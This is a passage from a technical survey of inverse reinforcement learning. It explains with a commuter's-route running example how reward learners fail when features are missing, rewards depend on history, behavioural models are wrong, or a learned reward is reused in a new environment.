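These comparisons favour the method. The simulated people's true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, so the method was searching a class that contained the right answer. In the experiments with one affected feature, the method was also given the identity of that feature and used all 100 queries on it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues justify this by saying that users can identify the feature themselves, which seems reasonable for a stove but less so for subtler effects. The learned features also sometimes failed to capture the case that motivated the work, where the stove is off and distance shouldn't matter. The researchers attribute this to the random sampling of queries, which can miss important parts of a continuous state space.

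Twelve people also taught their own preferences about a robot carrying a utensil, answering 100 queries for each of two features. They rated the calibrated features above the original ones even after 25 queries, and ratings levelled off between 50 and 100. But they disagreed about how context should matter. For distance from a person, six participants shared one general pattern and the other six described five variations on it. For distance from the stove, seven shared a pattern and five had their own. So the context effect may be reusable across one person's tasks, but it isn't safe to assume it is the same for everyone.

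The method needs base features that a person can judge one at a time, and the state must contain the relevant circumstances. If the robot has no reading of the stove's temperature, the person will give contradictory answers about two states that look identical to the robot, and no calibration can reconcile them.

### The order of events

Suppose the commuter has to drop her child at daycare and also wants a coffee. She wants to do the daycare first so that she doesn't have a hot drink in the car with a toddler. The learner's features count stops at the daycare and at the coffee shop. Both orders include one of each, so without discounting, any choice of weights gives the two orders the same return.

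Discounting breaks the tie, but it makes the preferred order depend on which stop has the larger weight. If the stops come one and two steps into the trip and γ = 0.9, going to the daycare first is worth 0.09 × (w_daycare − w_coffee) more than going there second. Suppose she chooses the daycare first nine times in ten. At β = 1, w_daycare must exceed w_coffee by ln 9/0.09 ≈ 24.4 to reproduce this. The model would then predict that she chooses the daycare practically every time on a trip with just one of the two stops, even though her preference about the order implies nothing about that choice.

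The reward becomes linear again with one bit of memory in the state and one new feature. The bit, m, is 0 until she has stopped at the daycare and 1 afterwards. The feature equals 1 when she is at the coffee shop with m = 1, so its count is 1 for the preferred order and 0 for the other. A learner that matches feature expectations can then reproduce how often she chooses each order. The new feature is the product of "at the coffee shop" and "has been to the daycare", so a preference about order becomes a preference for a combination once the state records enough history.

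But each bit can double the number of states, and the designer has to know what is worth remembering.

### What no reward on the current state can express

Giving every state and action its own reward would not have helped with the daycare. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks a reward can express in a finite environment if it depends only on the current state, action and next state. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no such reward captures.

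One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose each action in exactly one state. A version for the commuter is that she crosses the river twice a day, by bridge or tunnel, and likes to use a different crossing each way. The state records whether it is morning or evening. Whatever rewards a designer gives to the four combinations of time and crossing,

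V(bridge, bridge) + V(tunnel, tunnel) = V(bridge, tunnel) + V(tunnel, bridge)

where V is the value of a plan for the morning and evening. Both sides add up the same four rewards. If the two mixed plans are optimal, neither of the other plans can be worth more, so the equation forces all four to be equal. This is the interaction contrast again, with decisions in place of features. If the evening state also records which crossing she took in the morning, a suitable reward is easy to write down.

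Abel and colleagues also give a grid-world example, in which the task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward on the agent's position makes the four policies that do this strictly better than all others.

They also provide an algorithm that decides whether a reward exists for a given task. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", which consists of every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action.
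2. Compute the expected discounted visits of each acceptable and fringe policy.
3. Treat the reward of each state as an unknown, and require all acceptable policies to have the same return and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Maximize ε by linear programming. If the maximum is above zero, output the reward. Otherwise no reward expresses the task.

This program is close to the linear program for the worst-case loss in feature matching, except that here the visits are given and the reward is unknown, instead of the other way around. To use it on a feature set, a designer could replace each state's visits with feature expectations and solve the program to find out whether any weights express the task.

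They ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are easy to find, but not how often they matter, because the sets were random and not a sample of what people want. Some of the proofs' examples are also rather technical. One relies on a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no behaviour could reveal that preference.

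According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the restriction applies to rewards that use the environment's own state space, which is sufficient to predict the next state. A state that is sufficient to predict traffic need not be sufficient to describe what a commuter wants.

Adding memory to the reward doesn't make every preference expressible. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers other families of tasks, including risk-sensitive ones, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express them. Suppose the commuter wants her travel time to be predictable. She would be content always to take a 14-minute route or always to take a 20-minute route, but she likes tossing a coin between them less than either. The expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the two routes' expected rewards, so it can't be below both. This is true of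 any reward computed from a single trip, even one that depends on the whole trip, because a single trip doesn't show whether she tossed a coin.

### Learning what to remember

If the designer doesn't know what the state should remember, the learner can try to infer it, for example by learning a reward machine. This is a small finite-state machine that reads a label for each state the agent visits, moves between its own internal states, and outputs a reward at each step. The commuter's machine needs two internal states, for "child in the car" and "child dropped off". The label "daycare" moves it from the first to the second, and the label "coffee" earns a reward of 1 only in the second. Road position and machine state together form the state of an ordinary MDP. Once the machine's transitions are known, the reward is a weighted sum of indicator features, one for each pair of machine state and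 label, so the difficult part is inferring the transitions.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer the whole machine from behaviour alone. They assume a Boltzmann-rational expert and use simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer and fewer bad moves as it goes on:

1. Start with a random machine that has the right number of states.
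2. Randomly change a few of its transitions and rewards to get a new candidate.
3. Combine the candidate with the MDP, solve for the optimal action values, and compute how probable the expert's actions would be.
4. Always accept the candidate if it scores better, taking into account a prior that favours simple machines. Otherwise accept it with a probability that depends on how much worse it is.
5. Repeat with smaller changes and a lower temperature, then output the best machine found.

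The tests used three gridworlds. In the first, the expert had to recharge, but had to dry off first if it had stepped in water. In the second, it had to bring coffee to an office. In the third, it could choose between weak coffee, worth 1, and strong coffee, worth 2. Policies trained on the inferred machines earned average rewards of 1.0, 0.68 and 2.0, while the expert averaged 1.0, 0.55 and 1.37. The learner could beat the expert because only the expert was noisy.

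The results are encouraging, but the problems are tiny, and the learner was given the labels, the possible reward values and the number of machine states, which was three or four. The search space grows very fast with the number of states. With three labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 4,096 machines with two states, about 10 million with three and 69 billion with four, counting duplicates. The researchers also trained and tested each policy in the same gridworld, so a machine that stored the wrong information could have scored just as well if the difference didn't matter there.

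### Learning a rule instead of a score

Another approach replaces the numerical reward with a yes-or-no rule about the whole trajectory, such as "if you have been in water, dry off before recharging". In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) call such a rule a specification and define it as the set of trajectories that count as successes. They apply the maximum entropy principle with the success rate as the only feature to match.

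A rule can be scored by how much more often the demonstrators follow it than chance would explain. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule and q the share of trajectories that would satisfy it if the agent acted at random. The score is the number of demonstrations times the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q, or zero if p is below q. Suppose that on all five recorded trips, the commuter stopped at the daycare and then bought coffee. If a random driver would do this on one trip in eight, the rule "daycare, then coffee" scores 5 ln 8 ≈ 10.4. If a random driver would buy coffee on one trip in two, the rule "buy coffee" scores only 5 ln 2 ≈ 3.5.

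Computing p is easy, but computing q takes a lot of computation. The algorithm reduces this work by arranging the candidate rules by logical implication and going through them from strictest to loosest. If the same number of demonstrations satisfy a rule and a stricter rule directly below it, the algorithm skips the looser rule, because the stricter one is at least as hard to satisfy by chance and so scores at least as well.

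In one experiment, a robot was given the rules that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn the rule about drying off from five demonstrations. The algorithm computed q for 172 of the 930 candidate rules and found the correct one in about 95 seconds. The experiment used a single gridworld, and the correct rule was among the candidates.

The result depends heavily on which rules are on the list of candidates. By this score, the best possible rule is "take one of the five recorded trips", since a random driver would almost never satisfy it, and the learner would choose that rule if it were on the list. The method also requires a task with a yes-or-no outcome, so it cannot directly represent that strong coffee is twice as good as weak.

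Later work mostly tries to reduce the computation required. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses a compressed encoding of the MDP to replace a computation that grows exponentially with episode length by one that grows polynomially. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) handles very large or infinite sets of candidates by turning the search into a series of smaller problems, such as finding a small automaton that agrees with a set of labelled examples. Topper and colleagues found the 2017 method impractical for reward machines because it has to compare every pair of candidates in advance, and millions of machines make trillions of pairs.

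### Animals with changing goals

The same difficulties arise in modeling animal behavior, where there is no designer to ask about the reward. A thirsty mouse heads for water, drinks, and then goes somewhere else, so a fixed reward for being at the water port can't explain its behavior. One response is to let the weights change over time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses the reward φ(s,a)·w(t), which is linear in the features at each time t.

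Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, assume that the animal switches between a few hidden modes, such as seeking water and heading home, each with its own reward. Their model, SWIRL, includes history in two ways. The chance of switching modes depends on where the animal is, so a mouse that has just drunk and is still beside the port can be more likely to look for something else. Within a mode, the reward can depend on the last L states instead of only the current one.

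Ke and colleagues fit the model by alternating between two steps. They use the current rewards to estimate the probability that the animal was in each mode at each moment, then use those probabilities to refit the rewards by maximum entropy IRL and update the chances of switching between modes. They report that SWIRL outperforms models without history dependence on one simulated and two real animal datasets. Two of the baselines are special cases of SWIRL, so the comparison shows what the extra structure adds. They describe SWIRL as the first IRL model with history-dependent rewards, although the work on specifications and reward machines is older.

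Unlike a memory bit, a window of recent states doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which event matters. But with 100 locations, a window of three states gives up to a million histories, and the commuter's stop at the daycare would still drop out of the window after three steps. Ke and colleagues say they can plan exactly because environments in behavioural neuroscience tend to be small.

Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, model objectives that can either switch or drift gradually. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial. In mice learning a labyrinth, they tracked how the rewards changed with experience. Their models predicted held-out actions, which is better evidence than a close fit to the training data because a model with enough modes can fit almost any sequence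 of actions.

Good prediction still doesn't show that the modes are real goals. Suppose the commuter avoids the school road in term time and uses it during the holidays, and the learner has no school feature. A switching model with two modes, disliking the road and not minding it, would predict her behaviour well even though her preferences were the same all year.

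## When does the learner mistake a systematic preference for noise, and can it tell?

A maximum entropy model treats everything its weights can't explain as randomness in the expert's choices. A commuter with a firm preference outside the feature span can therefore look careless or indifferent between routes.

### A preference that cancels out

Suppose the commuter's four routes differ only in whether they pass Ana's house, Ben's house, both or neither. She gives a lift to each colleague whose house she passes. She enjoys the company of either, but Ana and Ben don't get on, so a trip with exactly one of them has a reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and a trip with both or neither has a reward of 0.

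| Passes Ana's house | Passes Ben's house | True reward | Commuter's trips | Fitted model's trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | ln 9 | 45% | 25% |
| no | yes | ln 9 | 45% | 25% |
| yes | yes | 0 | 5% | 25% |
| no | no | 0 | 5% | 25% |

At β = 1 she takes a route with exactly one passenger on 90% of trips. But half of her trips pass Ana's house and half pass Ben's, and a driver who chose routes at random would produce the same two averages. Both fitted weights are therefore 0, and the model predicts that she takes each route equally often. Its divergence from her behaviour is 0.368 nats, nearly six times the figure in the coffee example. Her average reward per trip is 1.98 on her own routes and would be 1.10 on the model's.

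However many trips it recorded, the learner would reach the same conclusion about someone who tossed two coins every morning to pick a route.

### A preference that fades

An omitted feature can also shrink a learned weight without reducing it to zero. Suppose the commuter chooses between two routes on each trip. One follows the river, which is worth 1 to her. On each trip, one of the routes also has roadworks, which the learner doesn't record. Avoiding them is worth 2 to her, and they are equally likely to be on either route.

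Her total preference for the river route is 3 on half of the trips and −1 on the other half, so she takes it 95% and 27% of the time respectively, or on 61% of trips overall. The fitted weight is therefore ln(0.611/0.389) ≈ 0.45. If the learner instead fixed the weight at 1 and fitted β, it would find β = 0.45. Either way, the learner infers that she is less than half as decisive as she is.

The small-reward formula for proxy weights doesn't capture this effect, because the roadworks and the river are uncorrelated. If avoiding roadworks were worth only 0.5, the fitted weight would be 0.94. The shrinkage also varies slightly with the true weight. If avoiding roadworks were worth 2, a true weight of 2 would shrink to 1.05, so the learner would slightly overstate the ratio between the two preferences.

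### Inferring β along with the weights

Many methods fix β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer it together with the weights. They call β the robot's "situational confidence", and they take a low value under every weighting as a sign that the person cares about something the robot can't represent. For demonstrations, the method works as follows:

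1. Restrict the weight vector θ to length 1. Otherwise the size of β would mean nothing, because only its product with the weights affects the predictions.
2. Start with equal belief in every combination of θ and β. The experiments used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.
3. For each demonstration x, compute its probability under each combination, which is exp(−βθ·Φ(x)) divided by the sum of the same expression over 1,500 alternative trajectories. Φ(x) is the list of feature totals, and the minus sign is there because θ contains costs.
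4. Multiply the belief in each combination by that probability, then rescale so that the beliefs add up to 1.
5. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, raise a flag.

Suppose the learner records 20 trips by the commuter with two colleagues, in the proportions above. For any weights it considers, β = 1 ends up 11 or 12 times less probable than β = 0.01, and β = 3 at least 27 million times less probable. The learner is right to raise the flag. But the probabilities in step 3 depend on her trips only through the feature totals, so 20 random trips with the same totals would give the same beliefs. A low β therefore shows that the weights explain little of her behavior, but not whether she chose at random or had a systematic preference that the features miss.

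Depending on the task, the robot could respond to the flag by stopping to ask for clarification, ignoring the input, asking the person to teach it a new feature, or planning with its updated beliefs. When β is 0, every weighting predicts the same behaviour, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the weights.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a kitchen table. The robot's three features are the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and its closeness to a laptop. When a trajectory optimizer perfectly demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the robot's belief concentrated on the correct weights and the highest β. When a person demonstrated the same thing by hand, the correct weights were still the most probable, but β was lower and the belief was less concentrated. The optimizer then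 perfectly demonstrated keeping the cup away from the person's body, which none of the robot's features captured. The belief spread almost evenly over all the weightings, at the lowest values of β.

### Demonstrations and corrections from real people

To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to the table. Each person gave a demonstration under each of four sets of instructions. The robot had the same three features throughout.

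| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Belief after single demonstrations | Belief after all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | yes | correct weights and high β for 10 of 12 people | correct weights, lower β |
| Avoid your own body | no | low β for every weighting | still lower β |
| Avoid your own body, from another starting position | no | for some people, high β on avoiding the laptop; for others, low β | low β, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
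| Stay close to the table | yes | no clear answer | correct weights, fairly high β |

The change of starting position produced the more worrying mistake. Some people's paths around their own bodies also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from these demonstrations the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop mattered. The laptop weight is again a proxy, and β does not reveal this because the robot's features explain the behaviour well.

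The table instruction produced the opposite mistake. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal motion was to lower the cup to table height immediately and then slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually. The robot had the right feature, but that feature still seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly.

It is also hard to choose the threshold below which β counts as low. In the laptop test, the most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had let the cup come too close to the laptop. The robot's features were complete, so ordinary human error caused this drop. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations, which would not include errors like these.

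They also adapted the method to physical corrections, where someone pushes the arm while it moves. The estimate of β compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖push‖² − ‖gentlest push‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. Suppose someone twists the arm to hold the cup upright, and the cup also drops a little. If the robot has a feature for height but none for tilt, it can calculate that a much gentler push would have lowered the cup by as much, so β is low. The usual learning rule would raise the weight on height anyway. The new rule multiplies that change by the probability that the robot's features explain the push.

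Twelve other people each made single corrections while the robot followed a fixed path. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Another 12 did four tasks in which the robot learned as they pushed it. It carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and it had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Regret was the difference in features between the robot's path and the correct one. Estimating β significantly lowered regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference when it was present (p = 0.9991).

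Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright.

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their work is that a robot lacking the right feature may still explain a person's input fairly well, and so mistake misspecification for slight noise. They expect this to be worse in more expressive reward classes, where some hypothesis may always fit. If the class were rich enough to fit everything, the robot would never detect misspecification. They suggest using more data, and more varied data. The evidence covers only simple motions with about three features.

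### Other reasons for a poor fit

Both a missing feature and a wrong model of how preferences produce behaviour can lower β, and Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish between them.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless when data is unlimited. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality and needs to recover the true ranking of all policies, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong β. If it needs only to identify the best policies, the expert just has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error. These results change little when the designer restricts the rewards, for example to weighted sums of features, provided that the restricted set includes the true reward. Because a wrong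 β doesn't affect the ranking of policies, shrinkage like that in the roadworks example does little harm to their ranking on the observed features, as long as all the weights shrink by about the same factor.

A wrong behavioural model need not cause a poor fit. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure error in the learned reward from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the reward ranks all policies correctly. They prove that any mistake in the learner's assumed discount factor, however small, can lead to an error of 0.5, which they call very large.

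Reward shaping explains why. Suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.89. The learner can add 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward without changing the behaviour it predicts, because this is pure shaping under its own discount factor. Under hers, the shaping term would be 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the learner has also added a real reward of −0.01Φ(s′) for entering s′. Φ can be arbitrarily large. If it is 500 at the bridge, the learned reward penalises her by 5 for every crossing, and the learner still predicts her behaviour perfectly.

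A learner with a few fixed features cannot represent an arbitrary Φ. The 2024 paper acknowledges that restricting the rewards may avoid some of these failures, but the true reward must then be in the restricted set.

Hong and colleagues are more hopeful, mainly because they assume that the data determine the reward parameters uniquely, which leaves no free shaping terms. Under this assumption, their bound on the expected squared error in the parameters is proportional to the error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate reply that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward. They therefore disagree about how much the reward can vary within its class and still fit the data equally well. It can usually vary less when the list of features is short.

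Hong and colleagues also tested a human bias in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from demonstrations by a policy trained to imitate ten people. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Their error was systematic, but it didn't reflect a preference for landing short. The more closely the learner's model of the pilot matched the people's actual flying, the more accurately it inferred the pad's position.

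The learner can also be wrong about which options the expert considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

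The same problem arises when a commuter doesn't know about the expressway. Suppose she knows of a 20-minute road and a 30-minute road and always takes the faster one. If the learner's list contains the 20-minute road and the 14-minute expressway, she appears to choose the slower road every day. The learner infers that she enjoys long drives, and this explanation fits her choices very well.

Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistakes a robot can make about a person's options, with 24 cases of each kind across four gridworlds. They measured regret, here the return the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options. When the robot only credited the person with extra options, including the best one, mean regret was 0.228. When it also overlooked some options the person did have, mean regret was 2.059, and the worst case was 24.7. Only with this last kind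 of mistake can the person's choice be the worst option on the robot's list, which teaches the robot the opposite of the truth. The median regret was 0 for every kind, so the typical mistake was harmless, but a few caused large losses.

The learner can easily detect such a mistake if the person chooses something that isn't on its list of possible choices. Otherwise, it may become overconfident or underconfident, depending on the kind of mistake, so its confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether it has made one.

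And sometimes people simply make errors, like the two participants who let the cup drift towards the laptop.

### What behaviour alone can't settle

The commuter who takes a route with exactly one colleague on 90% of trips may like having one passenger. Or she may not care about passengers and pick at random from the routes her navigation app shows her. If the app shows only the two routes with exactly one colleague on nine days in ten, and only the other two on the tenth, she produces the same 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. She could also dislike having exactly one passenger and plan so badly that she reliably does what she dislikes, which is absurd but fits equally well.

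Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. No policy splits uniquely into a reward and a method of planning. Even with a reasonable preference for simple explanations, the learner can't distinguish the true split from others that lead to high regret. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem either. They conclude that the learner needs "normative" assumptions, which can't be deduced from observations alone. For example, assuming that people don't reliably choose what they like least would rule out the absurd explanation that they do.

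A learner can't tell a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model unless someone first limits the possible models. Behaviour can then separate some of the remaining explanations. For example, if the app starts to show all four routes every day and she still takes the one-passenger routes 90% of the time, the app wasn't the reason she took them.

### Checks that look past β

The checks below assume that the designer trusts the Boltzmann model and the list of routes. They look for a pattern in the fitted model's errors.

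One check compares occupancy measures, which can differ even when the feature averages match. The commuter's share of trips is 20 percentage points higher than the model's on each route with one passenger and 20 points lower on each of the others. With 100 trips, the standard error of each share is about 4 points, so these differences are far too large to be chance.

These differences also help to identify the missing feature. If the designer adds a candidate feature with a weight of 0, the gradient (the expert's average minus the model's) shows which way the weight would move. For the product of "passes Ana's house" and "passes Ben's house", the expert's average is 5% and the model's is 25%, so the gradient is −0.20 and a negative weight improves the fit. For truck-free roads in the ten-route example, the averages were 90% and 64%, so the gradient is +0.26 and a positive weight improves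 the fit. This test requires a candidate that the designer can compute. Without one, a map of the differences still shows where to look, such as the central junction in the navigation task with a hidden variable.

With thousands of states and few demonstrations, most states have too few visits for this comparison, so the designer has to group states. When transitions are random, she should compare the actions taken in each state instead of the visits, so that chance transitions don't look like a preference.

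The learner can also check whether the expert deviates from the model in the same way each time she returns to the same state. Suppose the roadworks last for months, and the commuter faces each pair of routes twice. She makes the same choice both times in 76% of pairs, whereas a person with a weight of 0.45 and no hidden reason would do so in only 52%. Over 50 pairs, the expected number of repeats is 38 instead of 26, a difference of more than three standard deviations.

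But if the roadworks move at random every day, her choices on that pair are independent draws with a 61% chance of taking the river route, so no analysis of them could distinguish her from a less decisive person. Pairs in which one route has twice as much river would give a faint clue, since she would take that route 74% of the time, whereas the fitted model predicts 71%. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 1,800 choices, even if the fitted weight were known exactly.

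The third check is to refit the model in another environment and see whether the weights and β stay the same. If the city closes the route past both houses and the route past Ben's, the commuter chooses between Ana's route and driving alone. She now takes Ana's route on 90% of trips, and the weight on Ana's house rises from 0 to 2.20. In the roadworks example, a week without roadworks would raise the river weight from 0.45 to 1.

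The closest experimental evidence for this check comes from the demonstrations in which people kept the cup away from their bodies. From one starting position the robot's confidence was low, but from another, some demonstrations gave it high confidence in the wrong feature. Those demonstrations alone would have given the robot no sign of its error, but comparing the two positions would have shown that its explanation worked in only one of them.

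A stable fit doesn't prove that the features are complete, because the same proxy may hold in every environment tested. A change in β doesn't always point to a missing feature either. Drivers make more mistakes on an unfamiliar road or in heavy traffic, so β should fall there even if the learner has every feature the drivers care about.

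## What happens when the learned reward is used in a new environment?

Refitting a model in a second environment requires demonstrations there. These are often unavailable, because people learn rewards to plan in environments where the expert has never acted.

The feature-matching guarantee doesn't help in such places because it compares two policies on the same roads. The commuter's averages of 15.5 minutes and $3 come from her choices between one bridge and one back road. In a town where every route takes under 12 minutes, no policy can match them. Even if a learner could match them, they would be weak evidence of what she wants there, because different roads would have led her to different averages. A learner can reuse only the reward, and its loss depends on how wrong that reward is in the new town.

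### A bound for planning with a learned reward

Let R* be the true reward and ŵ·φ the learned one. In the new environment, π* is the best policy under R* and π̂ is the best policy under ŵ·φ. Write J* for returns under the true reward and Ĵ for returns under the learned one. Then

J*(π*) − J*(π̂) = [J*(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is optimal under the learned reward. Each of the outer brackets compares the returns of a single policy under the two rewards, so it is the expected discounted sum of the differences between the rewards along that policy's trajectories. This is at most ‖R* − ŵ·φ‖∞/(1−γ), so the loss is at most

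2‖R* − ŵ·φ‖∞/(1−γ).

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two steps to bound the loss in a target environment in terms of the errors in the recovered rewards. The factor of 2/(1−γ) can't be improved, because the earlier example with one state and two actions reaches it here too if the planner chooses the worse action in a tie.

The bound for feature matching had the same form but contained only ε, the residual left by the best weights. Errors in the learned weights didn't matter there, because the learner's feature expectations had to agree with the expert's. A planner in a new town has no such constraint. It does whatever its weights favour, so the distance must run from R* to the learned reward. If w° stands for the best weights, that distance is at most

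‖ε‖∞ + max |(w° − ŵ)·φ(s)|.

The second term alone can cause a loss, as in the town with no schools, where the commuter prefers a free 20-minute road to a 14-minute road with an $8 toll. Weights of −1 per minute and −1 per dollar would leave no residual in this town, so a bound on the loss based on ε would be zero. But the learner's weights are −1 and −0.25, so it takes the toll road and loses 2. Its reward is correct for the free road and 6 too high for the toll road, which is an error of 3 on each after subtracting a constant. A trip is a single choice, so 1/(1−γ) becomes 1 and the bound is 6. In the original town, the same weights scored the bridge and the school road each 3 too high, and the errors cancelled.

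The maximum in the bound covers every state in the new environment, including states where no demonstration limits the error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst state. The paper's EPIC distance compares two rewards on average over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the paper proves that this distance limits the loss even when the transition probabilities change. But the bound includes a factor K, which measures how much more likely the optimal policies are to make some transition than the chosen distribution is. For a uniform distribution over all transitions among 100 states with four actions, K could be as large as 40,000. *STARC*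 (2023) argues that the kind of loss EPIC bounds is not the kind that usually matters in practice, and proves that the EPIC distance can be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically under any transition probabilities.

### Ten routes with the trucks moved

In the ten-route example, the learner gave river routes a proxy weight of about 1.05 because most of them had no trucks, which the commuter wanted to avoid. Suppose she moves to a town where trucks use the river roads.

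| Follows river (x) | Truck-free (z) | Routes in old town | Routes in new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 4 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 4 |
| no | yes | 1 | 4 |
| no | no | 4 | 1 |

A planner that maximizes the learned reward always takes a river route. All five river routes have the same learned score, so we assume the planner picks among them at random. The table gives the share of trips on truck-free routes.

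| Who chooses the route | Old town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| The commuter | 90% | 90% |
| Planner maximizing the learned reward | 80% | 20% |
| Fitted maximum entropy model | 64% | 36% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

Under her reward, the planner's average falls from 1.76 per trip in the old town to 0.44 in the new one, while random choice earns 1.10 in both. The planner follows the learned reward more strictly than the fitted model does, which helps in the old town but hurts in the new one. A designer who compared the two in the old town would therefore choose the planner, which does worse after the move.

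The bound is the same for both towns because it depends on which kinds of route exist, and both towns have all four. The best weight on x by this measure is 0, which leaves a residual of 1.10. The proxy weight adds 0.52, so the bound is 2 × 1.62 = 3.24. The most that any choice of route can lose is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so the bound is useless here.

### Optimizing a reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when optimizing an incomplete reward must eventually do harm. In its model, the world's state has L attributes, and a person's utility increases with each. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 tightens as any attribute increases, so once the resource is used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a lower bound. A robot receives a reward that increases with only some of the attributes, and it changes the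 world step by step until that reward is as high as possible.

If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the robot's reward ends at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that its reward includes.

Their main theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for every u, every incomplete reward and every omitted attribute, utility is guaranteed to eventually fall to u or below if the floor on that attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails for some incomplete reward.

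Diminishing returns make the set compact if utility and the constraint are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, each attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resource per unit, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

For example, suppose an app plans the commuter's trips and can trade time saved, t, against safety, s, with t + s ≤ 0. Her utility is −e^(−t) − e^(−s), but the app's reward includes only time. The app starts at t = −1 and s = 1, where her utility is −3.09. Her utility rises to −2 at t = s = 0, then falls as the app keeps trading safety for time until safety reaches its minimum. If that minimum is −3, her utility ends at −20.1, and if it is −5, at −148. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a simulated recommender system with four attributes, whichever two the reward includes.

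An IRL planner meets some of these assumptions. A planner that finds the optimal policy optimizes completely, although the fitted maximum entropy model does not. Time is also a shared resource, because the discounted state visits of any policy add up to 1/(1−γ), so spending more time in one state leaves less for the others.

But the theorem requires every attribute to trade off against every other. In the old town, river routes and truck-free routes mostly went together. They trade off only in the new town, and you can't learn this from demonstrations in the old one.

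The assumption of diminishing returns also fails if the true reward is linear in the complete list of features, since every truck-free trip is then worth as much as the last. If the commuter's utility were 3t + s, the app that accounts only for time would make her better off without limit. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, utility also can't fall below the return of the worst policy. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an IRL planner must do badly, but it is a reason to check whether an omitted attribute competes with the rewarded ones in the new environment, and how far that attribute could fall.

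The incomplete reward in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model increases only with things the person values, but an IRL reward can do worse by favouring river routes, which are worth nothing to her.

They also prove that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitable reward is a gain in utility. They acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are many and unknown.

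### Treating unseen features as uncertain

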